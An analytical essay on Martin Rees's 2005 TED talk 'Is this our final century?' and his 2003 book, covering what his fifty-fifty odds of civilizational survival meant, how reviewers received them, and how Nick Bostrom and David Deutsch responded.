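# Martin Rees's 2005 TED talk "Is this our final century?"

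## The 2003 book and what its even odds meant

The British astronomer Martin Rees gave the talk "Is this our final century?" in Oxford in July 2005, at the first TEDGlobal conference. He argued that new technology makes this century decisive for life on Earth, an argument he drew from a book he had published two years earlier. People mostly remember the book for its estimate that civilization has no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. The posted transcript of the talk does not contain that estimate, although two other speakers at the conference, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch, discussed it. Understanding the estimate therefore requires reading the book and what Rees said about it afterwards.

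Rees, born in 1942, is a cosmologist at Cambridge. He grew up in Shropshire, the son of two teachers, and studied mathematics before moving into astrophysics in the late 1960s. Astronomers were then finding the first evidence of black holes, according to *Sir Martin Rees*, a BBC profile (Walker, 2003). He held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. He was not an authority on viruses or terrorism, and in *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with the magazine Vision, he said that he was no expert in many of the relevant sciences and had tried to quote people who were. But he had long worried about such dangers. He had lectured to student groups for years on arms control and the responsibilities of scientists, and in *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) recalls joining vigils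 and demonstrations as a student during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Rees called the book *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher deleted the question mark. The American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour* because, he joked, "Americans seek instant gratification".

### The book's case

Rees takes natural disasters as his baseline. A large asteroid or a volcanic supereruption could devastate the world, but the yearly chance of one is the same now as it was for the Neanderthals. If this century is more dangerous than earlier ones, the extra danger must come from people.

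Rees opens the prologue to *Our Final Hour* (2003) with some familiar dangers. He says that the world came through the Cold War partly by luck, and that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. A new standoff between great powers could bring back the danger, perhaps with bigger arsenals. He also cites the damage a growing population does to the climate and other species. Then he turns to his main subject, technologies that would give individuals or small groups the destructive power that only a few heads of government held in the twentieth century.

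Biology worries him most. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo searched for the Ebola virus in Africa without finding it. *Worst possible scenarios* (King, 2003) reports Rees's point that a later group might not need to search. By the time the book came out, Rees had bet $1,000 that there would be a biological disaster by 2020. He worries about accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and uses the word "bioerror" for a biological accident with effects as large as those of an attack, such as the escape of a fast-spreading germ from a well-run laboratory.

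His extreme case is a world with "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", where one person's irrationality or mistake could kill everyone. He doubts that society could ever reach that point, and compares it to a very tall house of cards. Long before then, perhaps within a decade, some individuals would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), a newspaper summary of his case, describes a possible aftermath in which the media amplify each attack, people realize that nobody can prevent the next one, and the disruption spreads until society "corrodes and regresses". A civilization could end this way without most people dying.

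The book also covers stranger risks, including runaway self-copying machines too small to see, superintelligent computers, and physics experiments that might destroy the planet or even the fabric of space. Rees calls the physics scenarios extremely unlikely. He includes them because they raise the question of who should decide whether an experiment goes ahead when it has real scientific value and a tiny chance of total catastrophe.

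Rees has less to offer on remedies. He told Newsweek's Brian Braiker in *The End is Nigh — Maybe* (2003) that slowing science down is probably not feasible and not even desirable, since scientists cannot foresee how others will apply their work. In 1933, for example, Ernest Rutherford, the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting energy from the nucleus as "moonshine".

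### What the odds refer to

Rees states the estimate near the end of the prologue. He thinks "the odds are no better than fifty-fifty" that today's civilization will still exist in 2100. A civilization can end while its people live on, so this estimate is not a forecast of extinction.

Much of the publicity applied Rees's even odds to the survival of the human species rather than of civilization. The description of the British hardback, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, gave "our species" a 50/50 chance. The British paperback, *Our Final Century* (2004), has the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. A blurb for the American edition, *Our Final Hour* (2003), applied the odds to "humanity", but Basic Books, describing the 2004 paperback of that edition, wrote that technology "could destroy our species" and gave no odds. Among journalists, King applied the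 odds to "humankind", and Walker opened his BBC profile with the human race's 50/50 chance, then quoted Rees's sentence about civilization a few paragraphs later.

Rees corrected this reading from the start. He told Braiker in June 2003 that the risk of "a severe setback to civilization" was probably 50 percent, but that "We won't be wiped out". When Vision's interviewers asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no. He meant a 50 percent chance of a setback "as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war", and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. Rees (2007), in *The Energy Challenge*, used the phrase "a disastrous setback". Fifteen years after the 2003 book, in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, he still called human extinction "most unlikely".

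Rees's even odds concern a civilizational setback, a disaster about as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, which most of humanity might survive. An existential risk, by contrast, is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The two would overlap if people never recovered from a setback, because humanity would then lose its long-term potential, but Rees gave no figure for that.

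Both Rees and his publishers contributed to the confusion. Within a few lines of the odds, Rees writes that misused technology could foreclose life's "human and posthuman future" and leave a universe of "nothing but base matter". Someone who reads the paragraph quickly will think the fifty-fifty odds apply to these existential stakes.

### What kind of number it is

The risk from asteroids can be calculated from the rate at which they hit Earth. Rees wrote in 2014 that a body a few kilometres across hits about once every ten million years, which gives any one person a few chances in a million of dying that way. There is no such rate for the collapse of a worldwide technological civilization, because it has never happened.

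The even odds are Rees's personal judgment. He introduces them with "I think", offers no calculation, and wrote in 2007 that he had "guessed" them. The headline summary of *Doom and Gloom by 2100* (Wakefield, 2004), a Scientific American profile, says that he "calculates" the odds, which makes them sound like a result of his scientific work. The magazine's editors were more careful in *Laying Odds on the Apocalypse*, where they called their own list of doomsday probabilities "informed conjecture".

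The nearest thing to a basis for Rees's even odds is the Cold War. He notes in the prologue that some experts put the cumulative risk of nuclear catastrophe in those years as high as 50 percent, and he later quoted President Kennedy's reported odds during the Cuban crisis, "between one in three and evens". He told Braiker that he would make the same sort of assessment for the coming century on the nuclear threat alone. Taken literally, that makes 50 percent too low for the total risk. If nuclear war carries an even chance of disaster and everything else together adds an independent chance of one in five, the chance of escaping both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. The words "no better than" allow for a chance below 50 percent, but in 2007 Rees still gave 50 percent "taking all risks into account", so he was evidently not adding up separate estimates.

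The book's one formal argument about humanity's prospects is the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, but Rees's even odds do not come from it. Rees explains the argument with two urns, one holding tickets numbered 1 to 10 and the other tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ticket and gets number 6. The chance of drawing that number is one in ten from the first urn and one in a thousand from the second, so the odds are 100 to 1 that the ticket came from the urn with ten tickets. Carter treats a person's place in the sequence of all human births as such a ticket. About sixty billion people have lived so far, which makes our place unremarkable if the final total is a hundred billion and surprisingly early if it is in the trillions. Carter concludes that people should bet on the smaller total.

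Rees was uneasy about this argument and said it reminded him of Orwell's remark about ideas only an intellectual could believe, though he also found the flaw hard to pinpoint. A 2004 blog post, *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles*, argues that the flaw is in the sampling, because nobody drew the present moment at random from the whole of human history, and people not yet born could not have been drawn. The result also depends on the starting odds, since someone who first thought the large urn a hundred times likelier would be at even odds after drawing the 6. In any case, Carter's conclusion is about how many humans will ever live, while Rees was estimating whether a civilization lasts until 2100.

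A judgment of this kind reflects how worried a well-informed scientist is after surveying the dangers, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a 40 percent chance from a 60 percent one. Rees suggested to Vision that the figure showed he was "very open-minded" about which way the century would go, which is closer to admitting ignorance than to making a forecast. In the same interview, however, he said that only an optimist could call such a disaster unlikely.

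Events will not soon show whether Rees's even odds were right, either. Over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100, a 50 percent risk is about 0.7 percent a year if the danger stays constant. On that assumption, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without the disaster was about 85 percent. Rees expected the danger to grow as technology spread, so the risk in the early years would be even lower. Someone who believed him should therefore have expected the first quarter of the century to pass without the disaster.

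### How reviewers took it

The philosopher A. C. Grayling gave the book its warmest review. In *Apocalypse Now*, he called it "lucid, calm, profoundly well-informed" and set it apart from the usual doomsday literature because Rees combines ethical seriousness with dispassionate logic. He also came closer than most to the meaning of the odds, describing them as the chance of getting through the century without a major catastrophe.

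Crispin Tickell, a former British diplomat, was less persuaded. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, written for the Times Higher Education Supplement, Tickell (2003) points to the long record of failed predictions of apocalypse and expresses "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognize the problems. That condition fits climate change, which gives decades of notice, much better than it fits an engineered virus. Tickell concedes that terrorists and careless scientists are far harder to control than governments.

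Turney (2003), reviewing the book for the Independent in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, calls the odds "pretty much guesswork" but finds no comfort in that. He complains about the book's remedies. Rees urges a smaller gap between rich and poor and asks people to prepare for surveillance of a kind once confined to police states. Then, Turney says, cosmology gradually takes over the book.

The physicist Robert Park admired the book's "brilliant essays" but rejected one of its dangers. Rees had granted that self-copying nanomachines were unlikely ever to consume the planet, but argued that even a tiny probability matters when multiplied by the whole human population. Park (2003), in *End of the world?*, puts the probability at zero. Bacteria are tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and they have not eaten the Earth because they run out of food. Rees's multiplication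 is a weak argument because the result depends entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Park also objects that caution has drawbacks. Had HIV appeared ten years earlier, he writes, doctors could not have identified an infection until the patient had full-blown AIDS.

The journalist Gregg Easterbrook criticized Rees and others predicting doom in *Wired*. *We're All Gonna Die!* (Easterbrook, 2003) argues from past accidents. Weaponized smallpox escaped from a Soviet laboratory in 1971 and killed three people, and weapons-grade anthrax escaped from another in 1979 and killed 68. Neither started an epidemic. Even the Black Death, in a society without sanitation or antibiotics, left most people alive. Easterbrook adds that worry about remote dangers distracts governments from confirmed ones, such as al-Qaeda before 2001.

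The record of leaks is evidence against any claim that an escaped germ must cause catastrophe. It is weaker evidence against Rees, because two leaks are a small sample and both involved existing diseases, while Rees feared new ones. Easterbrook also asks whether a plague could wipe out humanity, but Rees's even odds are about a serious setback, which a disease could cause even if it spared most people. The two men disagree less about the future than the essay's tone suggests, since Easterbrook accepts that altered germs are "a legitimate concern" and may become more troublesome as knowledge spreads.

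*Recent spate of doomsday predictions range from pandemics to killer asteroids*, a Pitt News article on the doomsday books of the period, reports that some scientists thought the fifty-fifty statement excessive. But Rees wrote in 2007 that many of his colleagues had thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did, and regarded him as an optimist.

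## What Rees said in Oxford in July 2005

Rees spoke for 17 minutes at the first TEDGlobal conference, which ran from 12 to 15 July 2005. The talk appears under an earlier title, *Earth in its final century?*, in TED (2005). He said he would talk first as an astronomer and then "as a worried member of the human race". The second part begins at 8:11 in the recording, nearly halfway through.

Rees (2005) opens *Is this our final century?* with slides of a comet just after an impact the week before and of a coastline on Saturn's moon Titan, where the sea is liquid methane. He moves outward to dying stars, then to a patch of sky a hundredth the size of the full moon containing hundreds of galaxies. He shows a computer simulation of 13 billion years in which gravity gathers slightly denser regions of the early universe into larger structures. He puts up a hazard sign before speculating that our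 Big Bang was one of many.

One slide in this half shows an ouroboros, a snake swallowing its tail, with atoms on one side and stars and galaxies on the other. The two extremes meet at the top, where physicists still need a theory that joins them. At the bottom are human beings, the most complex things known, who are midway in scale. Rees says that if you multiply the mass of a proton by the mass of the Sun and take the square root, you get 50 kilograms, within a factor of two of the mass of everyone in the room ("Well, most of you anyway"). The figure is closer to 58 kilograms, but his comparison still holds. He calls the science of complexity probably the greatest challenge of all and says it is changing the world faster than ever, which leads into the warning in the second half.

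### The argument

Rees mentions that his book is available in paperback, but the transcript does not include the even odds or any other figure for the chance of a disaster.

Rees's theme is that science now changes the world faster and in new ways. He says human physique and character have stayed the same for thousands of years, but drugs, genetic modification, artificial intelligence and perhaps brain implants may change them this century. He mentions artificial intelligence nowhere else in the talk. He says human damage to the climate and to other species is also unprecedented. Biotechnology and computing seem less harmful to the environment because they ease the pressure on energy and resources, "but they will have a dark side".

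The case he then makes takes less than three minutes. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. New technology could let one fanatic, or "some weirdo" with the mindset of a computer-virus writer, trigger a disaster.
2. An accident could do the same, through "error rather than terror".
3. Even a tiny probability of catastrophe is unacceptable if the consequences could be global.
4. Giving up the dangerous kinds of science is naive, because discoveries have good uses as well as bad ones and the discoverers usually cannot foresee either.
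5. People therefore have to accept some risk, and scientists have to work at limiting the harm, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did with nuclear weapons.

### One fanatic in a million

Rees put no numbers on the fanatic. The worry rests on multiplication, though, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a million people have the means to cause a global disaster, and each of them has one chance in ten million of doing so in any given year. Anyone who met one of these people would call them harmless. The chance that all million of them refrain for a year is 0.9999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 0.905, which leaves a 9.5 percent chance of disaster. Over 50 years the chance of disaster passes 99 percent. In general, if *N* people each have a yearly chance *p*, then

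chance of disaster within *t* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*).

If only ten people had that power, as with the leaders of nuclear states, the chance over 50 years would be about one in 20,000 at the same *p*. So the danger can grow enormously as more people gain that power, even if no one becomes more malicious. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses this kind of model to estimate how long any technological civilization, on Earth or elsewhere, is likely to last once thousands or millions of its members can end it.

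The 99 percent figure depends on some strong assumptions, including that people act independently and that each person's chance stays constant for half a century. If people copy one another, attempts bunch together, so the same average number of attempts leaves more years without an attempt than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out defenses. If police work, vaccines and other defenses stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the yearly risk would fall to 0.1 percent and the 50-year risk to about 5 percent. Setting *p* at one in a billion has the same effect, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion person from a one-in-ten-million person. The example shows why spreading a dangerous capability matters, but it can't establish how large the risk is.

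In 2003 Rees had doubted that the world could ever reach a point where millions of people each had a finger on a doomsday button. The arithmetic supports his doubt. A civilization with a 9.5 percent yearly risk would more likely than not suffer the disaster within seven years. Before the risk rose that high, as the number of capable people grew, it would probably go through smaller disasters that either set it back or made it clamp down. In Oxford Rees mentioned neither the millions of people nor his doubt. He spoke only of a fanatic triggering "some kind" of disaster, which is easier to defend and much less severe than the end of the world.

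Nick Bostrom later took up the worry in an academic paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks whether there is some level of technology at which civilization almost certainly gets devastated. One of his examples is home biology kits that would let anyone with basic training kill millions.

### Tiny probabilities

The principle that even a tiny probability of global catastrophe is unacceptable sounds like common sense, but it is hard to apply. There is a real case to try it on. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation cut the chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and the physicists went ahead. (Teller said he later ruled the possibility out altogether.)

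A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time equals about 7,000 deaths on average. That is a terrible toll for an experiment, but governments in 1945 were accepting far higher ones. If we also count everyone who would never have been born, the loss has no obvious upper limit. Rees's principle depends on something like this second way of counting, which he supplies in the last third of his talk, on the billions of years still to come.

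Taken literally, the principle would also stop almost all new research, since nobody can prove that any of it has exactly zero chance of causing a catastrophe. Rees did not want that, as his next criticism shows.

### Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. Rees summed up his article as "tremendous concern about robots taking us over" and added, "I don't go along with all that".

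Joy and Rees agreed about the danger more than Rees's aside suggests. Joy did write at length about robots, and he thought machines intelligent enough to replace humanity might be possible by 2030. But he was as worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because a germ or a tiny machine, unlike a bomb, can copy itself. In genetics he feared an engineered plague, like the one a grief-stricken biologist releases in a Frank Herbert novel. His warning of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" is very close to Rees's concern about a lone fanatic.

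They disagreed mainly about the remedy. Joy wanted relinquishment, holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the international ban of 1972. He also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it. He knew relinquishment would be difficult, because inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy.

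Rees told the audience that Joy called his solution "fine-grained relinquishment", but the phrase does not appear in Joy's article. It comes from a reply by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought Joy's proposal much too broad. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argues that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground and leave the expertise to terrorists. He preferred to give up only particular things, such as machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, and called this narrower policy "fine-grained".

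The mix-up matters because Rees's objections fit one version better than the other. He first objected that any discovery has good consequences as well as bad. Kurzweil had said the same against Joy, asking whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because terrorists might misuse the science. Rees also objected that a scientist "normally has no clue" what the applications of a discovery will be. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) had already called it arrogant to think that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. Both points count against a ban on areas of knowledge. They count much less against a ban on building a device that everyone already knows is dangerous, and a weapons designer has a very good idea of what the application will be.

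If scientists cannot foresee how their work will be used, they also cannot foresee that the good uses will outweigh the bad. Rees would presumably answer that the good uses have mostly outweighed the bad so far.

Rees concluded that "we have to accept the risks" to enjoy the benefits of science, less than a minute after he had called even a tiny risk of global catastrophe unacceptable.

On a charitable reading, the two statements are compatible because local hazards differ from global ones. *Dark Material* (Rees, 2006), a lecture he gave the following year in Rotblat's memory, develops the Oxford argument more fully and supports this reading. Rees points out that boiler explosions killed hundreds of people in the early days of steam, but each harmed only those nearby, whereas some modern experiments could cause harm worldwide. Society can tolerate local dangers and still refuse global ones.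 He adds that scientists should "plainly forgo" experiments that are themselves risky. Three months before Oxford, he had told an audience at Cornell University that the aim was to maximize the benefits of science while minimizing its risks (*Rees Discusses Global Challenges*, The Cornell Daily Sun, 2005).

This works well for a dangerous physics experiment, which somebody can cancel, but badly for the fanatic, who draws on skills and equipment spread across a whole field. Rees thought it would be hard to eliminate that risk "even with very intrusive surveillance". Here he accepts some chance of a global disaster in order to have biotechnology, and "unacceptable" can only mean that people should work very hard to reduce that chance.

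### Rotblat, Russell and Einstein

As a model for that work, Rees pointed to the physicists who had built the atomic bomb and then campaigned to control it. He said they were inspired by "the old Einstein", who failed to unify the laws of physics but served as a moral compass. The greatest living example was Joseph Rotblat, then 96. Rotblat had joined the bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get the weapon first, and he left when he no longer had reason to fear this. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament.

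Rees wanted "latter-day counterparts" of Rotblat among biologists, computer experts and environmentalists. He thought academics and independent entrepreneurs had a special duty, since they are freer to speak than people who work for governments or companies. Such people would help society choose "which doors to open and which to leave closed".

People can sometimes know what is behind a door before choosing whether to open it, even though Rees had just said that scientists normally cannot foresee the uses of their discoveries. "Normally" allows for exceptions, and the uses of a discovery often become clear later, while there is still something to decide. Rotblat, for example, did not have to predict what an atomic bomb was for. In the memorial lecture, Rees gives another example, from 1975, when leading molecular biologists held off from some experiments with the new technique of gene-splicing.

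That is a sensible position, but a pause on certain named experiments is hard to distinguish from the fine-grained relinquishment he had called "absurdly naive". His remaining disagreement with Joy is mostly about how much to give up and who decides. Rees was not confident that his own milder version would work either. He wrote in 2006 that there had come to be too many researchers, and too much competition among them, for such pauses to come easily, and that if one country acted alone, its best scientists would move to another.

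Rees also told the audience that Rotblat had "persuaded Einstein, as his last act" to sign a statement by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The statement, the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, warned that nuclear war threatened the human species. Rees repeated the claim in the memorial lecture, but the evidence is against it.

Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, recalls that it was Russell who approached Einstein, writing to ask his advice, and that Einstein responded enthusiastically and asked Russell to draft something. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* reproduces Einstein's answer to the draft, a three-sentence note dated 11 April 1955 replying to Russell's letter of 5 April. Einstein died a week later. Russell heard the news on a flight to Paris and thought the plan was finished, but found the signed letter waiting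 at his hotel. He had sent Einstein a list of 15 other people who might sign, and Rotblat was not on it. The Russell Archives' catalogue entry *BRACERS Record Detail for 13930* dates a letter from Russell to Rotblat about the manifesto to around 22 June, two months after Einstein's death.

Rotblat did supply the physics. In April 1954 he had explained the hydrogen bomb on BBC television and, following the official line, had suggested that it produced little extra radioactivity. A few months later a Japanese scientist showed him measurements from a fishing boat caught in the fallout of an American test. Rotblat worked out from them that the bomb must contain layers of uranium that made it far dirtier. He kept Russell informed, and in December 1954 Russell voiced his fears about nuclear war in a radio broadcast heard by more than six million people. The manifesto grew out of that broadcast.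 Rotblat published his finding after the US Atomic Energy Commission implied that fallout was no danger to health, although the British government tried to stop him. He signed the manifesto and chaired the press conference that launched it.

Rees's argument still holds after the correction. For biologists, a man who could persuade Einstein is arguably a less useful example than a specialist who finds a danger in his own field, admits that he misled the public about it and tells someone with a much larger audience.

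### Six billion more years

Rees said he had written his book as a general scientist, but that being a cosmologist gave him one advantage, an awareness of how much time lies ahead. Most educated people know that evolution has taken billions of years, but few remember that the Sun has been shining for four and a half billion years and has fuel for another six billion. He said that whatever is alive to see the Sun die will be as different from us as we are from bacteria.

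He then compressed the Earth's lifetime into a single year, in which the twenty-first century is "a quarter of a second in June". The arithmetic is nearly right. If the lifetime is 10.5 billion years, with 4.5 billion past and six billion to come, and a year has about 31.6 million seconds, a century lasts 0.30 seconds. The present one falls in the first week of June. Rees called this century special because it is the first in which humans can change both themselves and their planet.

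He ended by imagining aliens who have watched the Earth since it formed. For almost all that time they see continents drift and ice come and go, with sudden changes only when an asteroid hits or a giant volcano erupts. In the last millionth of Earth's history, vegetation starts to change quickly as people take up farming. Within the last 50 years, carbon dioxide rises, the planet starts emitting intense radio waves, and small metal objects leave it for orbit and beyond. Rees said the aliens could have predicted the death of the Sun, but asked whether they could have predicted these changes and what they would see in the next hundred years.

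Rees had already published most of this passage, in much the same words, in his newspaper article of April 2003, along with the line about the weirdo and the virus writers. In the article, he imagined life from Earth spreading as a "green sphere" until it filled the galaxy. In Oxford he asked only whether some spasm would "foreclose Earth's future", whether the biosphere would stabilize, or whether the metal objects would start "a post-human life elsewhere".

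This long view raises the stakes without making a disaster any more likely. Rees also asks the audience to care about creatures that would have almost nothing in common with them, and he gives no reason why they should. The long view also fits awkwardly with the first part of his warning. On the scale of his imaginary year, a civilizational setback that took a thousand years to repair would last three seconds, and by the end of June it would hardly matter. Only an existential catastrophe, one that ended humanity or permanently ruined its prospects, would still matter in December. Rees's closing words, that this "uniquely crucial century" will resonate into the remote future, are about a loss of that kind. His fanatic and his laboratory accident might cause one, but he doesn't explain how the disaster that followed would become an existential catastrophe.

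## How the talk was received, and the research field that followed

TED had run conferences in America since 1984, and Rees spoke at its first in Britain, held at Keble College. About 300 people attended, by invitation, at £2,500 each. Cadwalladr (2005), in *What's the big idea?*, reported for the Observer that most of their name tags included the word "President", "CEO" or "Professor". This audience suited Rees's message well, because he wanted academics and independent entrepreneurs to take the lead in limiting the dangers of science.

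BBC News reported both his science and his warning. Cadwalladr mentioned only his slide of the dying Sun, in part of one sentence. She had heard him in the same session as Craig Venter, who had sequenced the human genome and now expected to make a new species from synthetic DNA within two years. Biotechnology of that kind worried Rees more than anything else, but she did not connect the two talks. The only "global catastrophe" in the list of conference ideas that ends her article is a geneticist's guess at what might follow if people stopped ageing.

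### Bostrom's four studies

Nick Bostrom spoke the day after Rees. In his talk, *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (Bostrom, 2005), he named three problems: death, existential risk, and the fact that life is usually less wonderful than it could be. He spent less than three minutes on existential risk, which he called "a very neglected area", and said that only four recent studies had looked at how likely it was.

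Bostrom cited several estimates of the chance that humanity would fail to survive the century. The philosopher John Leslie had put it at 50 percent, as had Rees, the Astronomer Royal, "whom we heard speak yesterday". A third author, probably the American judge Richard Posner, gave no number but thought the risk significant. Bostrom said that in his own paper he had called any figure below 20 percent a mistake. He told the audience to take the numbers "with a big grain of salt", but he saw a consensus that the risk was substantial.

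Three of those four entries are flawed. Bostrom presented Rees's figure for civilization as one for human survival, although three years earlier his own paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), had separated existential risks from "endurable" disasters, which can be horrible but leave people able to recover. He counted even a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable. But he noted that a collapsed civilization might never rise again, for example because its predecessors had used up the most accessible coal and oil. Some unknown part of Rees's 50 percent therefore belongs in a count of existential risk.

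The figure for Leslie is also doubtful. In his own article, Bostrom gave Leslie's estimate as a 30 percent chance of extinction within five centuries. Spread evenly, that risk comes to about 7 percent per century. Even if Leslie had placed all of it in the twenty-first century, the figure would be 30 percent, not 50. The figure for Bostrom's own estimate was also slightly off, since the 2002 paper puts the risk at 25 percent or more.

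After these corrections, only one number in the tally measures the right thing over roughly the right period, and Bostrom had introduced it in the paper as "my subjective opinion". The consensus is also weaker evidence than it sounded because people who think the end of the world is very unlikely seldom write books about it, so a survey of such books will find worried authors. Bostrom knew this kind of problem well. The 2002 paper warns against concluding that life on Earth is resilient merely because it has survived so far, since nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't.

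He then estimated the value of reducing the risk. With about six billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be equivalent to saving 60 million lives. If future generations also count, and humanity could one day settle a large region of the universe, he put the number at 10 to the power of 32. On that reckoning, even the tiniest reduction in existential risk outweighs anything else a philanthropist could do.

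The 60 million figure doesn't depend on Rees's estimate, because a change of one percentage point is worth the same whatever the starting risk. But treating his odds for civilization as odds for human survival matters when anyone multiplies them by the number of people alive. A 50 percent chance of losing six billion people is an expected loss of three billion lives. Rees's even odds don't imply a loss anywhere near that large, since he thought most people would probably live through the disaster.

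### Deutsch's objection to the odds

The physicist David Deutsch thought it was a mistake to put odds on the question. He spoke before Rees and told the audience he expected Rees to discuss the subject "later in the conference", so he was answering Rees's book rather than his talk. Deutsch (2005), in *What is our place in the cosmos?*, correctly reported Rees's estimate as a 50 percent chance that civilization would survive the century. He agreed that it might not survive, but said the outcome depended "not on chance, but on whether we create the relevant knowledge in time".

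He had spent most of his talk preparing for that sentence. He argued that if the laws of physics allow something, only ignorance can stop people from doing it. He asked the audience to imagine a cube of space between the galaxies, as big as the solar system and about as empty as space gets. It would still contain a million tons of matter, enough for a space station full of scientists who knew how to collect and use it. Knowledge is the scarce resource, both there and on a polluted Earth. Most of the species and civilizations that have ever existed are gone, and he thought the only hope of being an exception was to keep creating knowledge.

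Deutsch concluded that people need to be good at fixing problems as well as avoiding them, because no precaution can prevent a problem that nobody has foreseen. He gave the example of medicine, which treats people who have been punched on the nose and does not just teach them to avoid punches.

Deutsch's comparison depends on the person with the broken nose being alive to see a doctor, whereas nobody can repair an extinction. Rees's main dangers had also been foreseen, since he had just written a book about them. Deutsch's historical example is poor too. He said that in the 1970s the best available science predicted an ice age that would kill billions, but most scientific papers from that decade that made a forecast predicted warming. His general advice still suits much of what Rees feared. Faster vaccines, for instance, would help against a germ that nobody had predicted, whether it came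 from an attack, a laboratory or a bat.

Deutsch returned to Rees in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Rees comes up at the start of the chapter on optimism: in Mochi's *Optimism*, a set of study cards on that chapter, the first card covers Rees's views and the second covers the difference between prediction and prophecy. Deutsch uses "prediction" to mean a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, such as the date of an eclipse. Prophecy is an attempt to know what nobody can know yet. The future of civilization depends on ideas that people have not had, and anyone who could describe those ideas now would already have them. Deutsch therefore classes Rees's even odds as prophecy.

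He also thinks prophecy tends to be pessimistic, because people can use what they already know to foresee a problem, but not a solution that no one has invented yet.

In March 2011 he made the same case to a group of transhumanists in Oxford, saying that the future of humanity is not like Russian roulette. Rees had used that comparison in his book, according to the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*. Nothing a player thinks of can change the one-in-six chance that the chamber is loaded, but a civilization can think of ways to change its odds.

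Several people answered Deutsch on the forum LessWrong, in *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*. One wrote that probability applies to people as well as dice, because it is "simply what happens when you reason from incomplete information", and people have incomplete information about the next hundred years. Another asked how Deutsch could know that guesses about the unknowable lean toward pessimism. If he does know, this person argued, he can make his own guess more optimistic until he no longer expects it to be too pessimistic or too optimistic. He can also set aside some probability for a solution that nobody has thought of yet.

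A man who had been at the talk proposed a test. Offer someone a bet in which one payout goes to those who back an event and another to those who back its failure, and let him choose his side. At some ratio of the payouts he will switch. If survival pays *a* and collapse pays *b* at that point, he is behaving as if

chance of collapse = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Someone who switches from betting on survival to betting on collapse when collapse pays three times as much is acting as if the chance of collapse is 25 percent, whether or not he believes in such probabilities. The test is flawed here because nobody could spend the winnings from a bet on the end of civilization. But a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines faces a similar choice, even if it refuses to give odds.

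Bostrom had made the underlying point in 2002. He counts the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere as a real risk at the time, even though the fear proved groundless, because people can only base decisions on what they know at the time. The same reasoning applies to Deutsch's own condition, since it is uncertain whether the relevant knowledge will arrive in time. Rees's even odds can be read as a guess at whether it will.

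This reply justifies giving a number but doesn't make Rees's number reliable. Doctors give odds for patients whose survival depends on treatment, but they have records of earlier patients, and Rees had nothing comparable. Deutsch is right that Rees's even odds were never a fixed fact about the world, as the number of chambers in a revolver is, because the odds should change if people act on the warning.

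Deutsch's view of knowledge raises a harder problem. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, the science writer John Horgan reports Deutsch telling him that "All evils are due to lack of knowledge", but Rees's fanatic is dangerous because of what he knows. Deutsch can answer that the victims would have been safe had they known how to stop him. That is probably true, but it leaves open whether defenders will learn faster than attackers. Horgan (2025), in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, complains that this outlook is too easily reduced to slogans. Deutsch had ended his Oxford talk by asking people to carve two slogans in stone, that problems are soluble and that problems are inevitable.

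### From the hall to the internet

Few people could have heard the talk if TED had not begun to put its talks online. Rees's was on TED's website by April 2007, when the blog *Objective Earth* recommended it under the title "Earth in its final century?". TED posted it on YouTube on 15 April 2008, according to Glasp, a site that summarizes videos. *Earth in its final century?* (2008), a listing by CSER, the Cambridge center that Rees later helped to found, has the same date. The center did not yet exist, so the date must come from the video.

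The talk had its present title by 30 July 2010, when another blogger reposted TED's notice as *Martin Rees asks* (2010). The new title is closer to the British book's, and TED had also changed the description. The description copied in 2007 opens with the origins of the universe and calls the century "a crucial moment for humanity". In the 2010 version, Rees "urges action to prevent dark consequences" of science and technology. That version also puts "a concerned member of the human race" in quotation marks, although he had said "worried".

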